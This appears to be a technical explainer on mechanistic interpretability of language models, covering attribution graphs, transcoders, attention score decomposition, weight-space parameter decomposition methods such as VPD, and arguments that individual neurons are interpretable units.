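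They measure this problem with two scores. Graph completeness (unrelated to the completeness formula above) is the share of the input to important nodes that does not come from errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens. The replacement score is stricter because errors accumulate along a path. If 80% of the input at each of three steps comes from latents, researchers can trace only 51% of the influence through all three. For one prompt, the 18-layer model's cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for graph completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

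Open tools now reach higher scores on small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. But these scores may not improve when other measures do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that transcoders that accurately predict each MLP's output can still perform poorly when they replace all the blocks together. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, which opens with an essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, one team trained GPT-2's transcoders further to bring the complete replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly.

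Graphs also leave out inactive latents, and sometimes a latent's inactivity explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that promote "can't answer" responses, and latents for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model invents facts about an unknown person, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" latents were inactive, but millions of latents are inactive on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the fictitious "Michael Batkin".

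### Why a head attends where it does

Because the graphs take attention proportions as given, they show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. In one prompt, "Aunt Sally" appears early and the text later reaches "Aunt" again. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. The graph doesn't show how the model found the word that had followed "Aunt", which is the whole purpose of an induction circuit. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options without showing how the model identified B as correct.

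Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. A head's attention score, before the model converts the scores into proportions, is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. If the residual stream at both positions is a sum of latents, the score splits into one term for each pair:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W uⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

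Here *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* are the strengths of latents at the query and key positions, *uᵢ* and *uⱼ* are their directions, and *W* combines the head's query and key matrices. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to names and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers made the latents for aunt and uncle names negative on the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names.

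For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to latents that mark an answer as correct. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by suppressing those latents at option B and adding them at the other options. They also used the method to explain how the model turns "small" into "big" when a French prompt asks for the opposite of "petit". Some heads respond to latents for "opposite" at the query position, and suppressing these latents made the model give synonyms such as "faible" instead.

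To work out which heads are responsible for an edge, researchers have to follow every path through the heads between two latents, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer, a path has 13 options at each layer (any one head or none), so five layers allow 13⁵, or more than 370,000, paths. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But they no longer used transcoders, so the edges through MLP blocks again depended on the input. Their method also explains each attention score separately, although the share of attention a position receives depends on how its score compares with all the others.

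Listing pairs of latents can also produce very long lists. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look for a few small subspaces in which queries and keys align, each with a meaning people can recognise.

### One prompt or every prompt

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. The joint review compares it to an execution trace, a record of the steps a program took in one run. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

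This also makes it harder to notice badly chosen nodes. The graph for a red square has two edges whether the nodes are properties or objects, because either red and square each affect one reader or the red square affects both. If objects have four attributes with ten possible values each, the graph for one object has four edges either way. The difference appears only in a circuit that covers every object, which has 40 edges if the nodes are properties and 40,000 if they are objects.

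Transcoders do provide connections that hold for all prompts, because the dot product of one latent's write direction and another's read direction never changes. Most of these virtual weights are hard to interpret, because interference creates large weights even between latents that never activate together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight *V* by a measure of how strongly the source *s* is active when the target *t* is:

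adjusted weight = V × E[a(s) a(t)] / E[a(t)]

*E* is the average over many texts. The adjustment made the connections of a latent for naming games much easier to understand, but it misses cases where one latent always prevents another from activating. The two are never active together, so their adjusted weight is zero.

Another way to reduce interference is to consider only the latents that are active on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues did this for sums of two numbers below 100, and most of the connections then made sense. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the answer separately. Some latents act as entries in a lookup table. For example, latents for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promote answers ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if the last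 digits were 9 and 9. Suppressing the latents for the 9 gave 91, although last digits of 6 and 6 would give 92, so this explanation is not exact.

It is uncertain whether the model uses a lookup table. Other researchers have found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. The joint review warns that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes because they are trained to preserve information, not geometry. As with the curve used to count characters, the table may list the results correctly without showing a simpler rule that produces them.

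Latents can also be too specific to support a general circuit. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries made the problem worse. Anthropic's attribution graphs relied on people to group related latents by hand. In July 2025, the company published a note on sparse mixtures of linear transforms, an alternative to transcoders.

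### The same output by different steps

An SAE still describes what a layer contains even when it divides the layer in an unhelpful way. A transcoder replaces part of the computation, so it can also be wrong by producing the right output through different steps from the model's. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admits to having underappreciated how radical the change from SAEs to transcoders was.

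Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each input. Two ReLU neurons per input do this exactly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned these same units. Olah then made one particular input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The layer being imitated was unchanged and treated *p* like any other input, but the transcoder now learned a latent that detects *p* and writes all three ones at once:

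p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

On *p*, this takes one active latent instead of three, so the sparsity penalty is lower. The same incentive favours a single latent for red squares over separate latents for red and square.

The transcoder and the real layer respond differently to a small change in the input. Let λ be 1 and *b* be 2, and suppose no other latent is active. On *p*, the latent has strength 3 − 2 = 1 and the output is correct. If the second input falls to 0.5, the latent's strength falls to 0.5, and so do all three outputs. In the real layer, only the second output would change. A reader of the transcoder's circuit would conclude that each output depends on all three inputs.

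Olah's proposed remedy uses this sensitivity to small changes, by adding a penalty to the training loss for differences between the Jacobians of the MLP block and the transcoder:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

In the toy model, this eliminated the latent for *p*, but some other latents were still slightly off. Olah doubts that transcoders should match a real model's Jacobian perfectly. If a model stores many features in the same neurons, part of its Jacobian reflects accidental overlaps between them.

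Cross-layer transcoders can diverge more from the network's own computation, because an early latent can write the results of later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this with a small network that computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. A longer post on the same work reports that a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents ever activated. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly from the inputs. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, recovered the second step.

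The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a latent's write vectors. One latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers counts as √4 = 2, while four separate latents that each write one such vector to one layer would count as 4 in total.

In real models the evidence is less direct. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and found that the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later ones. Ordinary transcoders trained in the same way showed no such pattern. The two methods also led to conflicting explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence. Where the next word is "sell", the ordinary transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20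 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these latents and suggested that the model had simply memorised the text.

The interventions favour the first account, at least in showing that the verb latents affect the output. But nobody knows the model's true circuit, and the researchers accept that the ordinary transcoders may have added a step that the model does not take. Giving up cross-layer transcoders would also have a drawback, since they generally had better replacement scores in the joint review's tests on GPT-2, even with the same number of parameters. The post proposes testing the original model by blocking what one layer passes to the next for the feature in question and seeing whether the behaviour survives. The behaviour should survive if both layers merely add to the same result, but fail if the second layer needs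 an intermediate result from the first.

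## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

A transcoder is a new network that imitates part of the original model, so it can reach the right output by different steps. Parameter decomposition instead splits each of the original model's weight matrices into pieces that add up to that matrix, so any selection of the pieces still gives a set of weights for the same architecture.

Most researchers find features in the activation vectors first, then work out how the weights connect them. Researchers who decompose the weights start by looking for pieces of the weights that each do one job, and the features are the directions that those pieces read and write. They start with the weights because, as Chughtai and Bushnaq argue, a layer's activations alone don't show which directions later layers use, such as *w* in the network that computes *x*².

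### Three versions of the method

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and a mechanism as another vector in the same space. A network's knowledge that the sky is blue, for example, may involve many neurons in several layers, but a single vector of weights could hold all of it. Removing that vector should change the output when the network uses the fact and have no effect otherwise.

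The method fits a set of these vectors, called components, which should add up to the network's weights. Each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank and lie in few layers. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output. It then keeps the most influential components and trains them to reproduce the output without the rest. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models. In the toy model of superposition, it found one component for each feature. But every component was as large as the whole network, which made the method far too computationally demanding for language models.

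Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called parameter subcomponents. In a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents the original network needs for each input, and training tests these predictions by removing random amounts of the others. Shi and colleagues report that these changes reduced the computation required and the method's sensitivity to settings.

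Random removal was too weak a test for language models because an optimiser could still find combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal ruined the output. In May 2026 Braun and colleagues, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which searches for such combinations during training. They also added a penalty to separate unrelated functions that share a subcomponent. VPD was the first version to decompose a full language model.

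### Importance values and masks

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents and a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Subcomponent *c* reads along *v_c* and writes along *u_c*. The number of subcomponents, *C*, can exceed the number of rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small.

A separate transformer receives the target network's activation vectors from every layer. For each subcomponent at each token position, it outputs a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay, while 0 means that removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged. To test this, training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

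m = g + (1 − g)r

Here *r* is a number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, the mask is always 1, and if *g* is 0.3, the mask can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 1. The remainder always has an importance of 0. The network then runs with the masked weights, and the loss is the KL divergence between its predictions and the original network's.

Training sets *r* in two ways. For random masks, each *r* is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For adversarial masks, an optimiser adjusts the values to maximise the divergence.

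An optimiser with complete freedom would be too strict, as Braun and colleagues explain with circuits in superposition. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each contribute either +0.01 or −0.01 to some value, at random. Their total typically has a size of about 0.1, which does little harm. If the optimiser removed only the negative contributions, the total would rise to about 0.5, and training would wrongly treat the inactive circuits as needed. The values of *r* therefore carry over from one batch of texts to the next, with a few updates each time, so the optimiser can't tune them to the noise in one text. In the main evaluation, all texts in a batch share the same values.

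The full loss has five terms:

| Loss term | Quantity | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence with the worst masks found | Mechanistically faithful | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence with random masks | Mechanistically faithful | 0.5 |
| Importance | Sum of *gᵖ* over subcomponents | Minimal | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Sum of *gᵖ* log₂(1 + *s*) over subcomponents | Simple | 0.0001 |
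| Remainder | Mean squared entry of Δ | Parameter-faithful | 10,000,000 |

The importance and frequency terms are averages over token positions. The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum of *gᵖ* closer to a count of the needed subcomponents. In the frequency term, *s* is the total of *gᵖ* for one subcomponent over the whole batch, so a subcomponent needed for many inputs is penalized more each time it is needed.

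A decomposition is parameter-faithful if its pieces add up to the network's weights, and minimal if each input needs as few pieces as possible. It is mechanistically faithful if every set of pieces that includes the needed ones gives the same output. It is simple if each piece involves as little computation as possible. Without the simplicity criterion, the whole network could count as a single piece.

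### Why the pieces have to be removable in any combination

Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the network still works when any of the unneeded pieces are removed, not just when all of them are. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both has no effect but removing only one does, so both count as needed.

Braun and colleagues justify this stricter rule with a deliberately bad decomposition. It has one component for each training input, which gives the network's output on that input and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. With all the other components removed, the output is always perfect, but the components form a lookup table that one could build without looking inside the network. The stricter rule excludes this table because the output is wrong when some of the other components stay on and interfere.

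It also discourages the splitting in which a larger dictionary cuts a curve into ever shorter segments. Suppose a matrix copies a two-dimensional vector, which takes two subcomponents. We could try replacing them with eight specialised ones whose directions are evenly spaced over a half-circle, and mark only the one nearest the input as needed. That one alone gives the right output for an input along its direction. But most of the others also respond to that input, and with all eight on, the output is four times the correct length. The remainder could cancel the excess, but the masks can remove the remainder too. An SAE avoids this interference because each latent, unlike a subcomponent, has its own threshold that can keep it off.

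The penalties then choose between the decompositions that pass this test. Consider the coloured shapes and a next layer with four ReLU neurons, each of which responds to one object and has a bias of −1. At least three decompositions of its weight matrix add up exactly. The frequency loss here assumes a batch with one of each object:

| Directions the subcomponents read | Needed per object | Frequency loss |
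|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 4.64 |
| The two diagonals: (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 | 1.58 |
| One direction for each object | 1 | 1 |

The importance penalty rules out the decomposition into colour and shape, which is right for this network because its neurons respond to whole objects. It doesn't distinguish between the other two decompositions, even though each diagonal subcomponent does two jobs. The one that reads (1, 1) activates the red-square neuron when the dot product is positive and the blue-circle neuron when it is negative. The frequency penalty separates these jobs, leaving one subcomponent for each object. Braun and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in real decompositions, where some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs depending on whether the dot product was positive or negative.

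The criteria do less well if the next layer has two ReLU neurons without biases, one reading red along (1, 0) and the other reading square along (0, 1). With separate subcomponents for colour and shape, an object needs one subcomponent on average, since a red square needs both and a blue circle needs neither. With diagonal subcomponents, the average is only 0.75, because no object has a component along both diagonals. So both penalties favour the diagonals, even though neither neuron reads along one. A patch of red with no shape, at (1, 0), would need both subcomponents if they were diagonal but only one if they were colour and shape, so enough inputs of that kind would reverse the preference. A decomposition of the weights therefore depends on the data, as a learned dictionary does.

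### A decomposed language model

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters. The method allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents but used only 9,972. On average, the model needs 205 of them, or about 2%, at each token position.

To compare VPD with transcoders, the researchers replaced all four MLP blocks with their sparse versions and measured the rise in prediction loss. VPD did better than transcoders trained the usual way, under all three ways of counting active units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to match each block's output. When Braun and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output as well, some did better than VPD, with a rise of 0.23 compared with VPD's 0.42.

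That advantage depended on the test conditions. These transcoders had trained on the original model's activations. When each one instead received activations that contained earlier transcoders' errors, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition, which suggests that the transcoders had partly adapted to their training set-up and that VPD had not.

Subcomponents were also about as easy to recognise as ordinary transcoder latents. To test this, the researchers had a language model pick out the one text that did not belong among several that activated the same unit. VPD scored well only when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

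The number of subcomponents in use stayed about the same when the researchers gave VPD between half and four times its original capacity. Sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed either, so VPD left the extra capacity unused. Larger transcoders used more latents. In the smaller transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents in the equivalent test. This matching result is weaker evidence against splitting, because subcomponents from different runs often have no match.

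Two VPD runs with different random seeds do not produce the same subcomponents. The average cosine similarity between a direction and its best match in another run was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with 0.13 for untrained subcomponents and 0.81 for ordinary transcoders. Braun and colleagues suggest that a network may have many decompositions that are equally faithful to its mechanisms.

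Part of the disagreement is harmless. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) point out in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that when a computation involves several dimensions, as copying a two-dimensional vector does, only the sum of its subcomponents has a meaning. The feature is then a plane or a larger subspace, and the individual directions within it are arbitrary. VPD can group subcomponents into larger components by how often inputs need them together, but the Goodfire researchers rarely used this grouping.

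### Attention jobs that span several heads

A subcomponent of an attention matrix can cover all the heads in a layer, which makes it possible to find jobs that no single head does alone. Leaving out the adjustment for distance between tokens, a head's attention score splits into one term for each pair of query and key subcomponents:

score = Σ_c Σ_d (v_c · xᵢ)(u_c · u_d)(v_d · xⱼ)

Here *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are the vectors at the query and key positions, and *c* and *d* index the query and key subcomponents. The write directions include only the entries that belong to that head.

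In the second attention layer, Braun and colleagues found a query subcomponent that the model needs at 96.7% of positions and a key subcomponent that it needs at 99.8%. Their interaction is strongest between nearby tokens and makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing this query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, whereas removing most others had very little effect. The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and some common linking words. That interaction makes most heads attend to earlier punctuation, over short distances in some heads and long distances in others.

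Another query subcomponent responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but its causal importance is usually high only after words such as "it" or "there", and not after "she". This is because a query affects attention only if some earlier position has a matching key, and the matching key subcomponents respond mainly to "it" and "there". A researcher who saw only the activations would probably describe a feature for linking verbs, but the importance values suggest that the subcomponent has the narrower role of detecting phrases such as "it is" and "there are".

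### Circuits of subcomponents

Subcomponents can also serve as the nodes of an attribution graph. For the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Braun and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction. Six were enough when the set only had to work with everything else removed, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

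The six subcomponents form two paths. One carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the next position through the last attention layer, and the other detects "lost" and promotes object pronouns. Removing one subcomponent of the first path from the full model changed its top prediction to "his".

But the circuit of six subcomponents is far from complete. When an optimiser chose which other subcomponents to switch back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that included adversarial masks kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was then 0.443. The researchers say the six can produce the answer but cannot suppress other pathways that favour different words. They believe the same problem affects much of the work that finds circuits by removing everything else and checking the output.

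Like other attribution graphs, these apply to only one input. Because they use gradients, they can also make a connection look too weak where an attention head is already near its maximum. The graphs also don't show the function that turns one subcomponent's value into another's. Braun and colleagues therefore don't consider an attribution graph a full explanation of the computation.

### Editing emoticons by hand

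Because each subcomponent has one read direction and one write direction, researchers can change what it does without training. Braun and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the third MLP block that responds to the opening character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but barely responds to the same character elsewhere. They replaced its write direction with a large vector that promotes the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

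They compared this manual edit with LoRA adapters, which are small trained corrections to a weight matrix. An adapter trained on only ten examples caused fewer unwanted changes than the edit near the emoticons, but more across the whole dataset. One trained on 947 examples did better than the edit on both measures. The researchers had picked the task because a few subcomponents seemed specific to emoticons. The edit confirms what this subcomponent does, but it isn't evidence that VPD is a better way to change a model.

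### How much the decomposition leaves out

With all the subcomponents on and only the remainder missing, the decomposed model works well. It does much worse once the masks remove what VPD considers unneeded. Braun and colleagues express this as the share of the original training after which the model predicted text equally well:

| Subcomponents left on | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|
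| All | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 11.8% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 8.0% |

The GPT-4 SAE recovered 10% when it replaced the activations at a single layer, whereas VPD decomposes the whole network. The comparison is rough because the two models differ so much in size and training. In any case, the 205 subcomponents that VPD selects at a typical position don't account for everything the model does there.

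Adversarial masks cause more damage as the optimiser takes more steps:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all the decomposed weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67, so little of the model's behaviour is left after 160 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents clearly matter. The theoretical argument against splitting assumes that no such combinations exist, so the flat count of subcomponents is better evidence against splitting than the argument is.

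It is unclear how robust a decomposition should be, since complete robustness would exclude valid circuits in superposition. Braun and colleagues suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if it withstands the removals that researchers are likely to make in practice. They also want researchers to be able to combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second input, the two sets together should explain both outputs.

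Another weakness is how VPD measures simplicity. Ideally, it would find the shortest description of the network's computation, but it uses rank and frequency as substitutes, and the researchers have no reason to think these are the best choices. In the network that computes *x*², for example, the frequency penalty would favour splitting *w* into one half for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, even though later layers use only the total.

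### Narrower targets and larger models

One way to make weight decomposition work on larger models is to decompose only what a chosen set of inputs uses. In July 2026 Vigouroux and Sharkey proposed a version of VPD that does this. Running VPD on the chosen inputs alone would leave the subcomponents arbitrary in directions that those inputs never use, so removing a subcomponent could damage unrelated behaviour. The targeted version therefore also trains on general text, where the remainder Δ stays fully on and handles everything the chosen inputs don't use.

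For CSS, a language for styling web pages, the method found 1,638 subcomponents in the same four-layer model, using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. With only these subcomponents, the model behaved much as before on CSS but failed on English text and other programming languages.

The researchers studied how a 12-layer model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They chose two pairs of subcomponents and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model then completed the first phrase with "pd" and the second with "np", and its output on most other text changed very little. This is stronger evidence than good reconstruction, because the decomposition is never trained to make such swaps work. However, the test covered two short memorised phrases, and the model is only about the size of the smallest GPT-2.

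The units again depend on the data. For the two import phrases, the targeted method found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model, while the same phrases activate 1,708 subcomponents of the full decomposition. Computations that always occur together in the chosen inputs can merge into one subcomponent.

Targeted decomposition may also miss backup mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms can produce the answer, the importance penalty favours keeping only one. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model with this kind of redundancy and confirmed that the method missed many of the model's attention subcomponents. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. Full VPD also favours keeping only one mechanism, which matters for anyone who wants to remove every copy of a fact.

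A rival method from September 2026 works on much larger models, though mostly one matrix at a time. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use a single sparse encoder both to find features in the residual stream and to switch subcomponents on and off. The active subcomponents then learn to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. The researchers compared this with VPD on one matrix from each of three models, using a test in which a language model had to find the odd one out among five texts. Guessing scores 0.20:

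| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | VPD | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

VPD did no better than chance on the two larger models, even with thresholds on its importance values. Adding a loss on the matrix's own output helped VPD only slightly. These results are a serious criticism, but they come from the developers of a competing method. VPD also needs careful tuning for each new model, so poor settings could explain part of the gap.

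Cao and colleagues left out the losses that make subcomponents add up to the original matrix and stay removable in any combination, because these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. As a result, their training doesn't guard against splitting the way VPD's does, and the subcomponents may not be a strict decomposition of the weights. In their formulation, a transcoder is a special case of the new method.

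## Neurons as the units of computation

Researchers can study a network's neurons without first training a dictionary or weight decomposition, which may give different units on each training run. Two people who study the same model therefore study the same neurons. The neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP block's output (apart from any constant bias), so they leave no reconstruction error. The objection to neurons has always been that people can't understand them, but in 2026 several groups argued that this objection was largely mistaken.

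### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The first evidence came from the image classifier InceptionV1. Besides the neuron that responds to cats and cars, Olah and colleagues described a circuit in which a car detector in one layer feeds into several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network spreading the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

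Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one neuron that responds only to French, but also one that responds to six unrelated sequences of tokens. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata recalls two low scores from 2023. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Bricken and colleagues concluded in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field moved to learned dictionaries.

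### Circuits of 200 neurons

A single active neuron changes nearly every coordinate of the MLP block's output, so a computation by a few neurons looks like one by thousands of units when measured in those coordinates. This weakens the evidence that seemed to support using latents as the units, which was that circuits needed far fewer latents than coordinates.

Arora and colleagues instead measured the neurons themselves, before the down-projection (the matrix that holds their write directions) mixes them. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made circuits for subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller. Circuits of SAE latents were still somewhat smaller when the researchers chose nodes with integrated gradients.

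They closed the rest of the gap with a method called RelP. It replaces every nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the given input, then estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output. For example, the nonlinearity in Llama's neurons multiplies a number *x* by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on *x*. RelP records this factor and treats it as a constant. It does the same with attention proportions.

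Gated neurons need another adjustment because they multiply two readings of the residual stream. Suppose the readings are 2 and 3, with a product of 6. Multiplying each reading by the slope of the product with respect to that reading gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the first and 3 × 2 = 6 for the second. These contributions add up to 12, twice the actual value. RelP halves each one, so they sum to 6.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also took one pass of gradient calculations, compared with ten for integrated gradients. The researchers used RelP only to select the neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model, so errors in the linear approximation could not inflate the scores.

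These circuits have relatively few neurons but many edges. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment, using 50 questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, they used RelP to pick out 257 neurons, then chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including groups for Texas and for naming a capital. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for "state". Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, led the model to name capitals of other states.

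The match between the groups is weaker evidence than the interventions, since the researchers selected neurons whose descriptions made sense. Some fit their group only loosely, such as a neuron in the Dallas group that responds mainly to Houston. In a broader test, changing the strength of the most important neuron for naming capitals, alone, made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions.

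### Rereading the car circuit

Cammarata helped discover the circuit in which a car detector feeds into dog neurons, but in the essay withdraws the original interpretation that the network hid the car feature among those neurons. If it had, some later neuron should read that particular combination to recover the feature, and Cammarata reports that none does. Cammarata instead attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

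Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture, which made its deep layers learn badly, and to weak tools for examining them. With an improved architecture of the same size, trained on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of neurons, the smaller versions should instead have had more arbitrary mixtures. This is the essay's best evidence against superposition as the cause of polysemantic neurons, because the two explanations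 predict different results. But it comes from image classifiers and depends on judging whether a mixture is a broad concept or an arbitrary one.

Cammarata proposes that the remaining unrelated-looking responses come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding during training to something related to what it first detected, then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" were an arbitrary mixture.

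A chain of small steps can connect almost any two topics, so this explanation is convincing only if researchers track the neuron's development during training, as Cammarata did in some cases. Whatever its history, the neuron is still ambiguous in the finished network, and a later layer that receives its signal may need other information to distinguish the phrase from the letters.

The essay's evidence also doesn't rule out superposition in the residual stream. Neurons far outnumber the stream's dimensions, so their write directions can't all be orthogonal, even if every neuron has a single clear function. Neurons could be good units of computation while the stream stores their outputs along overlapping directions.

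*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives Cammarata's new explanation that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both. The essay drew wide attention and some sharp criticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

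### What counts as one job

Gated neurons can output large negative numbers as well as positive ones, so the same neuron can add its write direction to the residual stream or subtract it. The essay calls each sign of a neuron's activation a "pole". Its most quoted estimate, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

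Counting poles separately makes the units look simpler. In the coloured shapes example, a gated neuron that is positive for red squares and negative for blue circles has two jobs, one at each pole. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons, and some of those neurons will still do different things at each pole. It is still reasonable to study poles, since the sign is easy to observe, but the claim that 90% of neurons have one job is different and stronger.

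The estimate also depends on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says including weak activations mostly adds related topics. In small samples limited to strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

The tool used to inspect a neuron can also affect what the neuron appears to do. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it was often active just before the word "boat". The tool had considered only the preceding text, so it missed the neuron's role in predicting the next word. The activations looked coherent when interpreted as preparation for the output.

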